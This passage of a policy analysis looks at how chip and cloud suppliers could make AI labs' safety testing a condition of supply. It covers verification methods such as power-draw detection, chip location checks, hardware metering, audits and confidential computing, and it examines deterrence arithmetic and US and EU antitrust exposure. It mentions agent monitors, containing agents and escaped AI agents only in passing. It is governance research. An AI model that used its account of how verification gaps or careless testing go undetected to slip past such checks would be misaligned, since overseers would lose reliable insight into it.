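Nvidia could require a lab to confirm that it has met its safety commitments before downloading each software update. However, the old version would keep working if the lab didn't update, and Nvidia couldn't tell from the confirmation alone whether it was true.

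A supplier can use a location check to find out whether a chip is still in the country to which it was sold. This helps enforce a ban on transferring chips, but provides little information about how a lab tests its models.

Future orders are the most useful of the four. Nvidia could ask a lab for an outside reviewer's verdict with each order. The check would happen often while labs want more chips, and Nvidia wouldn't need to see inside the data centre.

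A supplier could also measure a building's electricity use from outside. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The method doesn't rely on the operator's honesty, so it would suit a lab that runs its own data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work by the power draw of a single Nvidia chip. Both results are promising, but neither comes from a working data centre full of different jobs. The lab would also have to let somebody install the meter, and the meter would show only that training was going on.

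### Verification features in chips

Some researchers want to build the checks into the chips. The simplest proposal is to check a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key it holds, and the server times the round trip. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location in roughly this way, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

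A more ambitious proposal is metering, in which the chip counts its own operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance is used up, the chip needs a new licence. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.
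- A separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that watches everything going in and out. It would be easier to protect than the scattered blocks, but nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip down.
- The counters that Nvidia's chips already have for finding faults. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because anyone who controls the chip's low-level software can get at them.

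In April 2026, Ansari rated metering as still needing research and found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms had started that month, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Anthropic's current minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft end in 2033, so metering would arrive too late for most of the contracts that labs are signing now.

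Expert opinion on hardware checks is also divided. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Those estimates are for checks that rival governments could rely on, and a commercial contract could use weaker ones. Ansari thinks even a treaty should settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. A supplier could do the same, and a lab that broke a seal would have to explain itself to a company it depends on for compute.

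Nvidia has publicly opposed the most drastic feature, a built-in switch for shutting a chip down remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued that such a switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could use against the chip's owner. Nvidia also had a commercial reason for this position, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China.

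Reber's argument is strong against shut-off switches, because a single stolen key might disable hospitals and banks along with labs, but it is weaker against a meter that only reports usage. Nvidia could not use either device to find out whether a lab had tested its model. A meter would count the operations in a training run, which a cloud provider can already estimate from its bills.

### How the United States checks on exported weapons

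The United States has checked on its arms exports for decades, with help from its embassies. Its two programmes for doing this are better at locating weapons than at finding out what buyers do with them.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell abroad, including those for which buyers sign the end-use certificate described earlier. Embassy staff check that a buyer exists, that it ordered the goods, and that they arrived. They have generally made a few hundred checks a year, or one or two for every hundred licence applications. In most years a fifth or more have been "unfavourable".

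The department picks cases that look suspicious, and "unfavourable" can mean that the buyer didn't cooperate or that the paperwork omitted a middleman, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of exported weapons go astray. A compute supplier with limited staff should also focus on suspicious cases, but it would then have the same trouble estimating how common breaches are.

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Officers check most equipment while doing other work. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision goggles, they take inventory by serial number, usually once a year, and inspect the storage sites.

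The war in Ukraine strained this system. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that serial-number records were overdue for about $1 billion (59%) of the $1.7 billion of sensitive equipment sent there. American staff couldn't go near the front, so they relied partly on Ukrainian forces to scan and report their own weapons. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had stolen or diverted the equipment, so the figure shows only that the United States didn't know where much of it was.

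In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the two programmes checked the same kinds of night-vision equipment in the Gulf states differently, and that the Pentagon's programme was stricter. In March 2024 it reported that officials had sometimes recorded weapons as delivered to Ukraine while they were still on the way.

The GAO's most important criticism here came in 2022, when it examined American equipment in Central America and found that the Pentagon had not designed Golden Sentry to check whether buyers used equipment for its intended purpose. In Guatemala, the authorities had misused jeeps that the Pentagon had supplied, including to intimidate US embassy staff, and an inspector who only counted the jeeps would not have detected this.

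A compute supplier has some advantages over the Pentagon in verifying compliance. It has few customers, its chips stay in one place, and the data centre is not in a war zone. But compliance with a testing clause is harder to observe than where a jeep was driven, because it depends on what a lab's staff did before a release.

### How Microsoft found out about its Israeli customer

In 2025 Microsoft had to work out whether Israel's defence ministry was breaking Microsoft's cloud terms, which do not allow customers to use its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

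After reports that the Israeli military was using its technology in Gaza, Microsoft, with help from an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It added that it couldn't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

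On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

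Smith stressed that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. The reviewers had used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He thanked *The Guardian* and wrote that some of its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirmed these findings. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor.

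The Decoder objects that nobody examined what the stored files contained. That is a real gap, but Microsoft had promised its customers not to look, and it still acted. It had a specific allegation and records that fitted it, and the customer had been given a chance to explain. Northfield could use the same standard of proof with Calder.

The harder problem is that the first review missed all this. Microsoft's storage records presumably existed in May, but a large amount of storage in the Netherlands doesn't look suspicious unless someone knows what is in it. Interviews didn't help either, perhaps because the reviewers spoke to the wrong people or the right people kept quiet. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft later sent a team to look into the sales department that dealt with the ministry. Local managers had allegedly not been fully open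 about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. If that is true, the people closest to the customer had the most to lose by asking questions.

Microsoft has since said that it will improve the checks it makes before signing national security contracts. It has also given employees an anonymous way to report concerns about how the company develops and deploys technology. The reporting channel is probably more useful, since the information that mattered came from people rather than from the machines.

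### Documents, interviews and audits

Microsoft was trying to enforce a use condition, and the forbidden activity was at least taking place on its own machines. A practice condition is harder to check because much of what it requires happens in meetings, plans and judgement. Suppose Calder claims that it tested a new model for cyberattack skills before releasing it on 1 June. To confirm this, a reviewer would need answers to several questions.

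| Question | Main evidence | Do Northfield's records help? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model large enough for the clause to apply? | Training logs | Yes, if Calder trained it on Northfield's cluster |
| Did Calder run the test before 1 June? | Dated results and logs | Partly |
| Was the tested model the one it released? | Digital fingerprints of both | No |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | Interviews, and repeating some of the tests | No |
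| Did a manager cancel a test or bury a bad result? | Interviews, internal messages, reports from staff | No |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and any change to the weights changes the code. If the fingerprint in the test report matches that of the released model, Calder tested the released model. A match is easy to check and hard to fake, so the clause should require the fingerprint.

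The question about effort is the hardest. A model can look harmless because the testers gave it poor instructions or no access to the software that a real hacker would use, and the log would still show a completed test. To judge the effort, the reviewer would have to ask the testers what they tried and how long they spent, and then repeat some of it.

The reviewer can still check Calder's documents against Northfield's records. If Calder says it ran tests on 2,000 of Northfield's chips from 3 to 17 May, but the records show they were idle, Calder would have to explain the discrepancy. The reviewer can also use the records to spot a large training run that Calder never mentioned. The records make it riskier for Calder to lie to the reviewer, though they can't replace the review itself.

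The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists audits, software records, hardware checks and whistleblower protection as ways to verify what AI developers do. It considers compliance with safety testing verifiable now or soon. That seems right as long as the lab lets auditors in, and the model clause already provides for an outside reviewer. After what happened at Microsoft, the clause should also let Calder's employees contact the reviewer directly and forbid Calder from punishing them for it.

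### When the supplier is a rival

Under the model clause, a supplier that competes with the lab would get the reviewer's verdict but not the test results. But a cloud provider that builds its own models can still learn a lot from its ordinary records. If Google's model developers could see how many chips Anthropic was using and when a long training run ended, they could guess roughly when Anthropic's next model was coming and how large it would be. Anthropic has already warned investors about this risk, and a safety clause would give the provider a respectable reason to look more closely.

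The simplest remedy is to keep the two groups apart. The staff who run the cloud would send the relevant records only to the reviewer. The contract should list those records, since otherwise the provider could keep asking for more on safety grounds. Banks use similar internal barriers to keep their traders from seeing what their advisers know about clients. These barriers sometimes leak, so the lab should also have the right to audit who has opened its records.

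A technical remedy called confidential computing would go further. Some newer chips have a sealed area in which a program can run without the machine's owner seeing the code or the data. Calder and the reviewer could first inspect the program that would run the test. Calder could then put its model in the sealed area, and the reviewer could add the test questions. The chip would release only the score, signed to prove it came from that program. Calder wouldn't see the questions, the reviewer wouldn't see the weights, and Northfield would see neither.

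Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tried this in commercial data centres, and the UN board doubts that the seal would hold against every government. The seal would probably be good enough for a commercial contract, but it would prove only that a particular test gave a particular score. Somebody would still have to judge whether that was the right test.

Confidential computing also has a drawback for the supplier, because the better it hides Calder's work, the less Northfield can notice for itself. Heim and Egan mention that some providers have designed their services so that they can't see what customers do at all. A provider that sells this kind of privacy will depend almost entirely on the reviewer.

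### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to catch every breach. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose Calder would save $200 million by skipping a set of tests, mostly by releasing its model earlier. If Northfield found out, Calder would lose its next chips and then its cluster, which would cost it $3 billion. If the chance of detection is *q*, Calder's expected loss is *q* × $3 billion, so skipping the tests pays only if

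*q* × $3 billion < $200 million

which means that *q* is less than about 6.7%. Any chance of detection above 7% should therefore deter Calder, provided that it is only comparing costs. That is a low bar. If the reviewer examined one in ten of Calder's test records at random, and would always spot a missing test when looking at the right record, the chance would be 10%.

But this assumes that Northfield would impose the penalty. It might not if it owned shares in Calder or depended on Calder for a third of its revenue, and Calder would know this. Heim and colleagues warn that close financial ties give a provider and a lab unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. If Calder thinks there is only a 50% chance that Northfield would act on a breach, Calder's expected loss halves and the required chance of detection doubles.

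| Chance that Northfield acts on a breach it finds | Calder's expected loss if Northfield finds the breach | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 billion | 6.7% |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | 13.3% |
| 25% | $750 million | 26.7% |
| 10% | $300 million | 66.7% |
| 5% | $150 million | Impossible, even at 100% |

The one-in-ten check is enough only in the first row. In the last row, Calder would skip the tests even if Northfield were certain to find out.

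Reluctance also makes detection less likely, because a supplier that doesn't want to lose a customer has little reason to look hard for breaches. If an impartial Northfield would detect 20% of breaches and act on half of them, Calder's chance of a penalty would be 10%, which is enough to deter it from skipping the tests. If Northfield's dependence on Calder halved both figures, the chance would fall to 10% × 25% = 2.5%, and the expected loss to $75 million. Calder would then skip the tests and gain $125 million on average.

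A larger penalty wouldn't help if Calder doubted that Northfield would impose it, so threatening to delay a delivery may work better. Suppose a delayed delivery of chips would cost Calder $500 million, and Calder thinks it 90% likely that Northfield would carry out the threat. Calder's expected loss if caught is then $450 million, compared with $300 million for a $3 billion penalty that Calder thinks Northfield has only a 10% chance of imposing. The chance of detection needed to deter Calder is about 44% with the delay and 67% with the larger penalty.

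Random checks of one record in ten would fall far short of a 44% chance of detection, but the model clause doesn't rely on them. It requires a verdict from the reviewer before each release, so Calder could hardly skip the tests without the reviewer noticing. Careless testing is much more likely to go undetected. The reviewer might catch it one time in five, and at that rate even the $500 million penalty would deter Calder only if careless testing saved it less than $90 million.

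## Antitrust exposure

Competition law could undermine the argument's fourth premise, Cost, by forbidding safety conditions or making them too expensive to defend in court. Most of the relevant US law comes from two sections of the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 bans monopolising a market. A supplier that sets a condition by itself mainly risks violating section 2, and only if it is very large. Suppliers that agree on a condition come under section 1, which courts apply much more strictly to agreements between competitors.

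### One supplier choosing its customers

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), a manufacturer that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may choose its customers and "announce in advance the circumstances under which he will refuse to sell" (quoted in Fulda, *Individual Refusals to Deal*). Colgate, the soap maker, had been indicted for telling its dealers what prices to charge and refusing to supply those who charged less, but the courts sided with the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, still cites the case in its guidance to businesses.

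If Northfield published its safety standard and declined to serve labs that didn't meet it, it would be doing what Colgate did. The model clause differs because Calder would sign it, making it an agreement that section 1 could cover. This matters little in practice because courts judge most restrictions between a seller and its buyer by the "rule of reason", asking whether the restriction harms competition overall. Testing a model for cyberattack skills seems unlikely to harm competition.

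In a 1978 footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld sellers' safety restrictions if the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably connected to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. Its example was a 1970 case in which an appeals court let Wella cut off a wholesaler that was selling the company's professional-use-only hair products to the general public.

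Monopolists have less freedom to refuse customers. The Otter Tail Power Company supplied electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns wanted to run their own systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other companies' power to them. The Supreme Court concluded in 1973 that these refusals were "solely to prevent municipal power systems from eroding its monopolistic position", as quoted in a 2008 Justice Department report that the department withdrew the next year.

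In the other leading case, a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, stopped selling a joint ticket that it had offered for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. It had turned down profitable sales, which suggested that it was willing to lose money to weaken its rival.

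The U.S. Supreme Court has since read the skiing case narrowly. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's competitors complained that Verizon was slow to fill the competitor's orders for access to its telephone network. The Court found no violation and described the skiing case as "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2. It pointed out that regulators were already supervising and fining Verizon, and that judges might mistake normal conduct for abuse. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* reproduces the Court's more general reasons against forcing a company to share: it can discourage investment, it leaves judges to set prices and terms, and it makes rivals negotiate, which could lead to collusion.

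These cases affect Google and Nvidia differently. Google has sold compute to Anthropic for years, profits from it, and builds a competing model. If it cut Anthropic off over safety, Anthropic would argue that Google was doing what Aspen Skiing did. But that argument would work only if Google had a monopoly, and Google has at least three large competitors in cloud computing. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market.

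Nvidia probably does have that much of the market for AI chips, but it has little to gain from refusing a careless lab. The legal risk would come from applying the safety condition selectively. Collins (2014), a set of lecture notes from Yale, lists exceptions to the right to refuse customers, including a 1951 case about an Ohio newspaper that turned away advertisers who also bought time on the local radio station. If the labs that failed Nvidia's safety review were all moving their work to Google's TPUs, a court might see the two cases as similar.

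Collins also lists a 1960 case in which the drug company Parke, Davis had its wholesalers stop supplying retailers that cut prices. The Court held that the company went beyond Colgate's right to refuse by drawing others into enforcing its policy. Nvidia often sells to cloud providers rather than directly to labs, so it might need a cloud provider's help to cut a lab off. That would also be an agreement, although a court would probably judge it leniently if the condition had nothing to do with prices.

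A supplier that refuses a customer should write down why. In 1992 the Supreme Court said that a firm's right to refuse its competitors exists only if it has "legitimate competitive reasons". The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, contrasts this passage with the Court's later attitude in the Verizon case. A supplier that documented its concern about liability for an escaped AI agent would be in a good position under either view.

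### Parler's antitrust claim

Parler's lawsuit over its removal from AWS included a claim under section 1. Parler alleged that AWS had dropped it to help Twitter, a larger competitor that had signed a multi-year contract with AWS a few weeks earlier. AWS denied discussing Parler with Twitter.

Judge Rothstein called Parler's evidence of an agreement "dwindlingly slight". She saw no sign that AWS and Twitter had acted together, and didn't accept AWS's gentler treatment of Twitter as proof.

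Although this decision came on an emergency request rather than after a full trial, it shows how hard it is to prove that one supplier's refusal was part of a conspiracy. A lab that lost its compute would need evidence of contact between its supplier and another party, such as emails in which two cloud providers discussed the lab's safety record.

### When suppliers agree

The U.S. case closest to a shared safety condition is the Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). Radiant Burners, a small company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, a trade body, tested burners for safety, usefulness and durability, and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Its members included gas distributors, pipeline companies and makers of competing burners.

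Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice but didn't get the association's seal. It sued, claiming that its burner was safer and more efficient than some the association had approved, and that its competitors influenced the tests, which weren't objective. It also claimed that two local gas utilities refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal. The refusal mattered most because nobody would buy a burner they couldn't get gas for.

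The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant Burners hadn't shown that the public was worse off. The Supreme Court reinstated it in a short unsigned opinion. The Court held that an agreement to withhold gas from unapproved burners was illegal by its nature, so Radiant Burners did not have to prove wider harm. It also did not matter that the company was too small for its failure to affect the economy.

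In *Radiant Burners*, the Supreme Court decided only whether the company's claims, if true, described an antitrust violation. It did not find that the tests were rigged. But if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to rent chips only to labs whose models had passed a common test, and their own staff helped design the test, a lab that failed could make many of the same claims.

The suppliers would want to argue that lives were at stake, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges unsafe.

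The trial court never investigated whether competition was dangerous, as the defendant claimed, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Courts applying the rule of reason consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so they don't accept the defence that competition itself is dangerous. Justice Stevens wrote that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people. An industry that wanted an exemption should ask Congress, which had already granted some to farmers' cooperatives and insurers, among others.

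Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, thought this went too far. They agreed that this particular rule was much too broad, but wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a profession's rules.

The judgment in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* leaves some room for a shared testing standard, because the engineers had restricted price competition and a testing standard wouldn't. The Court accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition. Suppliers could argue that one standard saves labs from having to pass five, or that it lets an unknown lab prove it is as careful as Anthropic. Proving that the tests prevent disasters, which is the main reason to want them, wouldn't be enough to win.

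Under the same opinion, antitrust law allows an individual engineer to refuse to discuss price until she understands the job, but the members could not agree to do so together.

### Which boycotts are automatically illegal

After *Radiant Burners*, it seemed that any group boycott might be illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns it without examining its effects. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest had expelled one member, Pacific, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates in its last year as a member. It said the others were punishing it for running its own wholesale business. The cooperative said Pacific hadn't reported a change of ownership.

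In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had held a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of Pacific automatically illegal because Pacific never got a hearing. The Court reasoned that such cooperatives usually help small shops compete with big ones and need rules to function. Expelling a member is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something competitors can't do without. Otherwise, courts should look at the expulsion's actual effects.

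Justice Brennan listed three features that automatically (per se) illegal boycotts had generally shared. They often cut the victim off from a supply, facility or market it needed to compete. The companies behind them were frequently dominant, and there was generally no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. He added that a boycott could be illegal per se without having all three features. The law firm Severson treats all three as necessary in a note on a later case, in which journalists challenged a Hollywood press association's membership rules.

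An agreement among the biggest cloud providers would have the first two features. The outcome would then depend on the third, specifically whether a judge believed the argument that the agreement would save labs from several sets of tests. If so, the judge would probably go on to weigh the agreement's effects in full, which can take years. Otherwise, the judge might follow *Radiant Burners*.

The notice periods and neutral panel suggested earlier to treat labs fairly would do little to reduce antitrust exposure. Brennan wrote that procedural protections could not save a boycott that was illegal per se, and that their absence could not make a legal boycott illegal. Better procedures would make the suppliers look more reasonable, but the suppliers would still have to defend the agreement itself.

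Losing a private antitrust suit is expensive because the plaintiff collects three times its loss. Suppose that Northfield and two other providers agree on a testing rule and withhold chips from a lab, which loses $400 million in profit. The lab could claim $1.2 billion. It could collect the full amount from Northfield, which under federal law could not make the other two contribute. If Northfield's lawyers thought there was a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost would be $120 million, before legal fees. The rule earns Northfield nothing, so its general counsel would need a very good reason to approve it.

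### European law

The EU has similar rules in Article 101 of its treaty, which covers agreements, and Article 102, which covers abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violating either. Dominance is easier to establish than monopoly is in the United States, since EU courts presume it at a 50% market share and have found it at about 40%. EU law is therefore stricter with a large company acting alone, although in some ways it is more open to agreements with a public purpose.

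The main case on safety is *Hilti v Commission* (1991). Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, made nail guns and the cartridges and nails they use. When other companies started selling cheaper nails that fitted its guns, Hilti's responses included refusing to sell cartridges to customers who would use them with rivals' nails. The Commission fined it 6 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro.

Hilti said that its competitors' nails were dangerous. The EU's Court of First Instance observed that Britain, where the dispute arose, already had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti hadn't asked those authorities to act. The court said it was not a dominant company's job to get rid of products it considered dangerous, rightly or wrongly. The EU's highest court dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994.

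*Hilti* is the most awkward judgment for a supplier that wants to act alone. If Nvidia stopped supplying a lab in Paris because it thought the lab's models were dangerous, the lab would cite the judgment and point out that the Commission's AI Office exists to deal with dangerous models. Nvidia could answer that Hilti was attacking competitors' products, whereas Nvidia hardly competes with the lab. I expect this difference to matter, but Google couldn't make the same argument about Anthropic, because the two compete.

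*Hilti* also shows how a supplier could turn a good safety condition into an antitrust problem. A rule that labs must run an effective monitor on their agents would be a safety term, but if Nvidia required them to buy its own monitor, Sentry, it would be doing roughly what Hilti did when it required cartridge buyers to buy its nails too.

The EU's starting point on refusals to supply is a 1998 case in which Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice set a demanding test. The refusal had to be likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller company and lack an objective justification, and the network had to be indispensable.

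That test may not protect a cloud provider. In 2025 the Court ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its car dashboard system. It held that the refusal could be illegal even if the app could compete without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for other companies' apps. Clouds are also built for outside customers. A dominant supplier also needs a good reason to drop a regular customer placing ordinary orders. That rule dates from a 1978 case in which United Brands, the seller of Chiquita bananas, cut off a Danish distributor that had joined a rival brand's advertising campaign.

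The Android Auto ruling allows a company to refuse access to its platform if granting it would endanger the platform's security. A dominant cloud provider could therefore safely require Calder to contain the agents it runs on the provider's machines. A rule on how Calder tests models before release would be harder to defend because it has less to do with protecting the platform.

In 2002 the EU Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the ban was a reasonable way to keep lawyers independent. Its 2023 Super League judgment, about football, limited this reasoning to agreements that do not have the object of restricting competition. A joint refusal to supply compute might well have that object, and if so could not be justified this way.

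Suppliers could still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They would have to show that the agreement brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that its restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court following *Professional Engineers* would not have weighed those environmental benefits.

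Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, agreements on sustainability standards are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if participation is open and voluntary, members may set stricter rules for themselves, and they don't exchange sensitive commercial information, among other conditions. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, but nobody has tested whether they also cover preventing AI models from attacking hospitals.

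### Five ways to set a condition

The ratings in the table are judgements, since no court has decided a case about safety conditions on compute.

| Who sets the condition | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone, for every frontier lab | Low | Moderate | It may choose its customers and gains little by refusing a careless one. In the EU it is probably dominant, so *Hilti* applies. |
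| A cloud provider that also builds models, alone | Low to moderate | Moderate, or high if it is dominant | It profits when a rival lab is delayed. Ending a profitable contract with that lab would look like the Aspen case. |
| Several cloud providers, by agreement | High | Moderate to high | They would jointly control something labs need, as the gas utilities did, and in the US safety is no defence. |
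| Several suppliers, each deciding separately to cite the same independent standard | Low | Low to moderate | There is no agreement between them. The risk rises if they discuss their plans, or if one of them controls the standard. |
| Suppliers obeying a statute | Very low | Very low | The legislature made the decision, and the suppliers only carry it out. |

The fourth row needs care. American law allows companies to do the same thing at the same time if each decides for itself. Northfield may notice that Amazon has started to require compliance with the EU code's safety chapter and do the same, but it may not consult Amazon first. It also shouldn't announce that it will adopt the chapter "if the other major providers do", because the FTC has treated such public invitations as unlawful even when nobody accepts them.

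The standard also has to be independent in practice. In the early 1980s, an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A steel pipe maker and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel company from antitrust liability. The EU's chapter is safer in this respect than a standard written by an industry body, because independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, although the labs and their suppliers all commented on it.

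The fifth row applies only to a legal duty. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that oil companies could fix prices because officials knew and approved. Suppliers that adopted a common condition because a White House official encouraged them would be in the same position. Even a statute protects only the conduct it authorises. The New York Stock Exchange had a legal mandate to police its members, but it lost that protection in a 1963 case because it made its members cut a broker's telephone lines without notice or a hearing.

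### Existing investigations

Nvidia and the cloud providers would be taking these risks while already under scrutiny from competition authorities. According to press reports, in 2024 the Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia and the FTC took the lead on Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC then began a broad inquiry into Microsoft that included its cloud business. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud providers and labs could affect rivals' access to compute and give the providers sensitive information about the labs.

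Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK cloud spending, and recommended investigating both further. That November the European Commission began to examine whether their cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rules for the largest platforms, and said it aimed to finish within a year.

A chip supplier that refuses foreign customers can apparently face antitrust scrutiny abroad, as Nvidia did in China. When Chinese regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, they made Nvidia promise to keep supplying China on fair terms. American export controls then stopped it from selling its best chips there. In September 2025 the regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law in connection with the deal, but gave few details.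 Weeks later, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

None of these inquiries is about safety conditions, but regulators already looking for ways Microsoft might use its cloud to disadvantage other AI companies would scrutinize a new clause about those companies' models. A cautious supplier might show them the clause before adopting it.

### Requests for relief in 2026

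In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Miller (2026) explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

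A joint limit on the pace of AI development is harder to defend under antitrust law than a testing standard. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered research ventures from triple damages and from being automatically ruled illegal. It also covers bodies that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

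Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was very alarmed by companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the two together would protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.

Ferguson's suspicion would also apply to a supplier's condition, because a large lab has a testing department and a start-up doesn't. The model clause reduces this problem by covering only very large models, which start-ups can rarely afford to train. But a lower threshold would help the biggest labs keep their lead.

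Others doubted that anyone needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs none "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any lab that had a concrete concern. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without a waiver, and cited cooperation among airlines as a precedent (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

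Kanter and Lehane are probably right about sharing test methods or warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq notes that their statement doesn't necessarily resolve the antitrust questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. It would be even less help in resolving those about an agreement to withhold chips.

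Companies have had no general guidance on collaborating with competitors since the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for public comment on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't published one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance. A company can also request a business review, in which it describes its plan to the department and asks whether the department would sue. The answer is useful, but it wouldn't prevent a lab that lost its chips from suing for triple damages.

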